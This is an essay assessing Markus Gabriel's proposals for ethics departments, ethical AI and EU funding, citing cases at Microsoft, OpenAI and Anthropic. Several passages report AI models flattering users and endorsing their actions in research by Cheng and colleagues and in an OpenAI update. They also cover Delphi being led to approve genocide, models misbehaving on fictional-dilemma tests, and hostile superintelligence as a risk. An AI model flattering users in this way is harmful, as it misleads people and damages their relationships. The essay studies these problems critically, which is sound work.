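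In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people. In a recording that Platformer obtained, an executive explained that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The remaining members warned in a memo that a new image generator could imitate living artists and reduce their income, and suggested ways to limit this. Staff said Microsoft adopted none of the suggestions before it began testing the tool with the public. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. In March 2023 it cut the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

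Microsoft said that it still had its office for responsible AI and that more people were working on these questions in its product teams. This may well be true, and a company can reasonably decide to spread ethicists among its engineers. But the timing still counts against Gabriel's proposal, because Microsoft shrank a team that had access, practical experience and the right mix of skills just when the company had the most to decide. The team also had no power to require an answer to its memos before the launch.

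The most recent case involves safety researchers, who study whether AI models are dangerous, rather than ethicists. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

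The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

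An outsider can't easily tell who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and someone who cares about safety can break them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI fired him over the part of his work that let people outside the company check its claims. Either way, the researchers were supposed to examine the same company that decided whether they kept their jobs. A CPO would be in the same position unless the contract provided otherwise.

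### A philosopher who shapes a model

Amanda Askell has had more visible influence than any of these groups. She is a Scottish philosopher with a doctorate from New York University and has led the work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how Claude should behave and why. Askell was its main author, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude.

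She helps make the product rather than running an ethics department that comments on other people's products. Her role fits Gabriel's demand that philosophy be at the centre of technological development, and it fits his idea of philosophers and engineers working as equals better than a separate department does.

Her case is favourable to him in another way, though, because good character helps sell an AI model. Customers generally want one that is honest, tactful and unwilling to help criminals. Writing the document gives a philosopher a say in how the model answers, for example, a question about a friend's suicide. It doesn't by itself give her power over how fast the company builds stronger models or who it sells them to, where ethics and revenue are more likely to conflict.

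### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical talk that improves a company's reputation without changing what it does. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), after serving on a group of 52 experts that wrote AI guidelines for the European Commission. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that kill without human control. By his account, others in the group insisted on softening these into "critical concerns". He concluded that industry encourages ethical debate partly to delay binding laws.

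A company that pays its ethicists can easily use them to legitimize decisions it has already made. Suppose management decides in March to launch a product in June and consults the ethics department in May. The ethicists can't realistically stop the launch, so they improve the warning label, and the company truthfully announces in a press release that the product passed an ethics review. The ethicists may have done some good, but they have also lent their name to a decision made without them. If they object too often, managers may invite them to fewer meetings.

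Gabriel's moral realism makes this problem worse. If a department claims to discover moral facts, and not just to offer an opinion, its approval is more useful to the company's publicity staff. Gabriel sees the danger, and told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the worst thing is when entrepreneurs call themselves the moral leader. But his warning is about how executives talk, and it doesn't protect an ethicist who disagrees with them.

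The best reply to the objection is that independent critics usually know too little. Microsoft's team could examine the image generator before the public saw it, whereas Google's council would have depended on what Google chose to present. Frances Haugen could reveal Facebook's research on teenage girls only because she had worked there. A company could give outside evaluators an employee's access and the right to publish. That would help a great deal, but the evaluators would still arrive after many early design choices had been made.

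It makes sense for a company to employ ethicists, provided they have powers that don't depend on management's goodwill. The law already has models for this. Under European data protection law, many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who may be an ordinary employee. The company must involve the officer early, may not tell them how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management. In the United States, a university needs a review board's approval to run federally funded research on human beings. Most of the board's members can work for the university, but at least one must have no connection with it, and university officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected.

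A CPO with similar protection could have made Microsoft's executives answer the memo about artists before the public test began. In a case like OpenAI's, the contract would also have to state in advance what the ethics staff may tell outside evaluators, and let someone other than management judge whether the staff broke the rules.

A full veto is riskier, since a CPO can be mistaken about the moral facts and might insist on the filter that rewrites people's messages. A safer arrangement would let the CPO delay a launch until the board had replied to the objection in writing, and a regulator could ask to see the reply. The board could still go ahead, but it couldn't later claim that nobody had warned it. If Gabriel is right that doing good is profitable in the long run, this arrangement should cost a company very little. A company that hires a CPO but refuses to grant even a power of delay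 probably expects doing good to conflict with making a profit, and has already decided to put profit first.

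## AI built for moral progress and European policy to fund it

Besides ethics departments that bring philosophers into technology companies, Gabriel wants companies to build technology that makes people better at ethics. In *The New Ethics of AI* at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, Gabriel (2024) proposed that people cooperate to build an AI system for studying and improving human moral thinking. He expected it to produce new insights into "who we ought to become".

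In *Gutes tun*, which appeared the same year, Gabriel calls his proposals on AI more radical than his ideas about sustainable products. The last chapter, "Next Generation Ethics of AI" in the English edition, is about AI. The introduction mentions one use of AI models, mainly as a research tool that could help us understand how people in different cultures and social groups think, act and judge, and so find out what we all have in common.

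Two years later, in *Ethische Intelligenz*, it has become more like a companion. phil.cologne (2026), a philosophy festival where Gabriel presented the book in June, describes AI agents that understand our values and support us morally as well as technically. Lüber quotes the book's description of a machine embedded in daily life, "incessantly reflecting, correcting and expanding us". Gabriel calls this ethical AI, as opposed to an "ethics of AI" that sets limits from outside.

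The companion is riskier than the research instrument. Scholars can debate the instrument's results before anyone acts on them, but the companion may be advising someone who is alone at midnight and has just had a fight with her sister.

### From a quarrel about the rubbish to moral progress

The extract in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) sets out the basis of Gabriel's main argument. He thinks language serves mainly to express feelings and only secondarily to describe the world. A couple's quarrel about who takes out the rubbish, for example, is never only about rubbish. People who type their worries into a chatbot therefore reveal their inner life, including parts they aren't aware of.

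Language models find patterns in all this. Gabriel concludes that they already "know" (his quotation marks) us better than all psychotherapists, pastoral carers, neuroscientists and social scientists put together.

Gabriel thinks ethics begins when we learn to put our feelings into words. We need to do this before we can tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. For example, someone who keeps having fits of rage should learn to control them, while someone who never tells another person that they love them may miss the love of their life. He concludes that if AI can help us understand our feelings, we can and should build AI that improves us emotionally and morally.

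The claim about how well machines know us has some support. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell had a program rate people's personalities from the pages they had liked on Facebook. With about 300 likes, its ratings matched people's own answers to a questionnaire better than their spouses' ratings did. Its ratings also predicted some life outcomes better than people's own answers did. But the study compared the program with friends and relatives, not therapists, and a personality score covers much less than someone's soul.

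Gabriel also writes that chatbots keep getting better through their constant exchange with us. This is true only over a longer period, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed during a conversation. The company may use the conversation to train a later model, and many chatbots keep notes on their users.

The step from feelings to ethics is weaker. Suppose a man learns from a chatbot that he checks his wife's phone out of jealousy and a fear that she will leave him. With this better understanding of himself, he may stop checking, or he may find subtler ways of keeping her at home. Naming the impulse was useful, but to see that he should restrain it, he also needed to know that his wife is entitled to her privacy.

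### How Gabriel changed his mind about language models

Gabriel used to think much less of these machines. In Edge's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, he treated AI as a set of models of thought processes. In *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI* ("Value and the human being in the ethics of AI"), an essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation probably from 2022 or 2023, he argued that AI systems seem intelligent because people use them to solve human problems. Without that human context, he wrote, they are just computers running certain processes. He thought nobody could yet model empathy, and he called it mistaken and ethically dangerous to believe that machines might make better moral judgements than we do.

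In *Der Irrtum gehört zur Intelligenz*, a blog post about Gabriel's book *Sense, Nonsense, and Subjectivity*, Sohn (2026) reports that Gabriel also called ChatGPT a "bullshit engine". Sohn takes the phrase to refer to the difference between a plausible sentence and knowledge.

Gabriel has since withdrawn part of this. Jelinek reports in *Can AI Scale Ethics?* that he now speaks of a "previous Markus" who argued that a model of thinking doesn't think, just as a map isn't the territory. Gabriel now answers that a model aircraft is still an aircraft, and that language models think without being conscious. Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know* quotes him as saying of AI systems, "These things think," in a conversation with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann.

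Gabriel has also changed his mind about emotion. *Brain and Beyond* (2025), his abstract for a lecture in Bonn, describes an "emotional turn" in which AI systems began to treat language as carrying hidden feelings. In *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), a Gulbenkian Foundation interview, he dates this turn to around 2022 and says nobody intended it. He also says AI spreads human subjectivity across large networks, and calls this "distributed subjectivity".

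Gabriel still denies that the models are conscious and still thinks that what they offer comes from human beings. The new proposal doesn't obviously break the rule in his Adenauer essay that we must never delegate our ethics to non-human agents, because someone who asks for advice can still decide for herself.

Gabriel gives more attention to whether the models really think than the question warrants here, because a program can, without thinking, point out that a draft email sounds furious. Two other objections in the Adenauer essay matter more, and both apply to his new proposal.

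One concern is that AI may judge more consistently than people do and so block moral progress, which requires us to change our judgements. A system trained on the opinions of parents in 1880 would have consistently approved of beating children. The other concern is that data sets at best show what people think is right, and people still have to debate whether those views are correct. Gabriel wrote that anyone who tries to teach machines ethics from such data is going round in circles.

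### Flattery and good advice

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle ran into this second problem in 2021 with Delphi, a system they had trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. It predicted fairly well what people would say, but users soon got it to answer that people should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. Today's models are much harder to fool, but even a perfect Delphi would only predict what people believe, which, according to Gabriel's own realism, doesn't settle what is right.

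People seem to like moral advice from AI. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and asked 900 Americans to rate his advice and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, the participants found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

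This is a respectable result for the machine, but the experiment measured how good the advice seemed, and advice can seem good because it is what someone wants to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

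Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

These models are now more than a year old, and companies can reduce flattery if they try. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of its release, because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

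The result is still a serious problem for Gabriel, who thinks that ethical AI needs a working business model to come about. If customers prefer the adviser that makes them worse at apologising, it will sell better than a more ethical one. Gabriel recognises a similar danger. He notes in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung extract that chatbots always encourage us to carry on talking, and he told the Gulbenkian Foundation that the systems detect emotional patterns in order to manipulate people for large corporations.

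Gabriel's theory of error also explains what is wrong with flattery. As Sohn summarises it, we discover our mistakes because other people see the same thing from another angle and correct us. If a chatbot is told only one sister's side of a quarrel and agrees with her, she misses the correction that the other sister could have offered.

There is a more modest version of ethical AI that I'd expect Gabriel's critics to accept more readily.

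An AI built for moral progress could correct false beliefs about the world and leave the moral conclusion to the user. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model, which answered their specific reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Gabriel thinks that propaganda and fake news hide the moral facts. If he is right, a machine that counters some of the propaganda would contribute to moral progress without having to identify any moral facts.

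### An ethics that software can learn

Gabriel asks for more than this. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung extract, he says he wants "an ethics that can be translated into software" (translated from German). In the Adenauer essay, he had said that forgiveness, debate, compassion and resistance are by nature not algorithmic and so cannot be programmed.

He could reconcile the two by pointing out that developers train a language model's conduct through examples and explanations, much of it in ordinary prose, rather than programming it rule by rule. Anthropic tested this approach on older versions of its model Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026). After the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories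 of AIs behaving well also helped.

Training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits. So reasons and advice seem to carry over to new situations better than practice on similar cases does.

But the study concerns the model's behavior and doesn't show that anyone who took its advice became a better person. Anthropic also chose the values in the constitution, so the training can make a model follow them more reliably but can't show that they are correct. A model that does well on tests and audits may still behave badly in situations they didn't cover.

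### What the EU AI Act covers

Gabriel says that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mention consciousness, feelings or our inner life, and he finds it ironic that the EU passed it shortly before the revolution in language models. That timing fits the draft, which the European Commission published in April 2021, but not the law. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and legislators had added rules for general-purpose models of this kind.

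Gabriel is right about consciousness but wrong about feelings. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Most other emotion-recognition systems count as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

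Gabriel could have made a better criticism, which is that the Act leaves a gap for text, where he thinks AI has entered our inner life. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer may not use software to detect anger in the voices of call-centre staff, but the ban doesn't apply if the same software analyses their typed messages, because text alone isn't biometric data. The Act's ban on manipulation does cover text, but only where serious harm is likely.

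### Hostile superintelligence

In *Gutes tun*, Gabriel lists superintelligent AI systems that turn against our societies and infrastructure among today's real dangers, along with nuclear war, deadly pathogens and the destruction of ecosystems. All of them could lead to human extinction. He answers that we need a positive vision.

He used to take the danger less seriously. In a note to the Adenauer essay, he accused Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous, of describing futuristic systems and ignoring the real ones. More recently, according to Das Goetheanum, he said that AI would become dangerous if thinking didn't depend on living bodies, and he leaned towards the view that thinking doesn't depend on them.

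Yet his proposals barely address this danger. A kind and honest European assistant wouldn't stop a hostile system that somebody else had built. His plan could help indirectly, if research on ethical AI produced training methods that other developers adopted, or if European test labs looked for dangerous behaviour as well as bad advice. The AI Act, which he considers out of date, does more because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one of those risks.

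### A European fund for ethical AI

Gabriel's own policy proposals are mostly about investment. He thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China. The publisher's text in Schweitzer's *Ethische Intelligenz* promises a way to resist "unscrupulous" corporations from both countries. He proposes an "ethics tech" programme for start-ups that turn ethical principles into technology. A European centre for ethical AI innovation, comparable to the European Investment Bank, would invest in companies that see ethics as a chance to innovate. These companies would also need computing power, shared data storage, test labs, international partners and an attractive European market.

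Europe already has some of this. The EU's "AI factories" give start-ups access to public supercomputers, and since 2023 the EU has co-financed test facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Gabriel would add the condition that the product be ethical.

Gabriel also wants to find partners outside Europe. India is his prime example, and he names Japan, Brazil, Chile, Canada and Australia too. He thinks "European values" have to become concrete in exchange with like-minded partners, and that invoking them isn't enough. He already has a connection in Japan, where he has been Senior Global Advisor at the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy since 2024, as Schweitzer notes. One of the institute's founders is Jun Sawada, the chairman of the telecommunications group NTT, which develops its own language models. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it matters here mainly as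 a place where philosophers meet industry.

An Indian woman might ask an ethical AI whether she should marry a man from a lower caste against her parents' wishes. If the developers have trained it to reflect the values common in her district, it may advise her to obey. If they have trained it to treat caste as a prejudice, many local users will call it a European import. Gabriel's realism commits him to saying that one description of her situation is better than the other, but the developers would still have to find out which, and then sell a product based on that answer.

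If doing good is as profitable as Gabriel believes, why does ethical AI need public money? One reason is that start-ups everywhere lack capital and computing power. The experiments on flattery suggest a better reason, which is that users may pay more for a product that serves them worse. A public fund can support the better product until people learn to tell the difference. But this justifies public funding only to the extent that the market doesn't reward doing good by itself.

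The fund's hardest task would be choosing whom to support. The European Investment Bank excludes some activities, such as making tobacco products, that are easy to identify. It is much harder to check whether software improves anybody's morals. For example, a start-up might sell a talking companion for lonely pensioners. Its founders say that it encourages people to ring their families, but the company earns more the longer they talk to the machine. Both may be true, but applicants would mention only the benefits of their products.

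The fund could deal with part of this problem by paying in stages. After a first grant, outside researchers would run a trial in which some pensioners get the companion and others don't, and count how often each group sees or calls other people. For an app that advises on quarrels, the researchers could ask the other person in the quarrel whether things had improved. Such trials wouldn't establish moral facts, but the fund could use the results to identify and stop funding products that leave people lonelier or more self-righteous.
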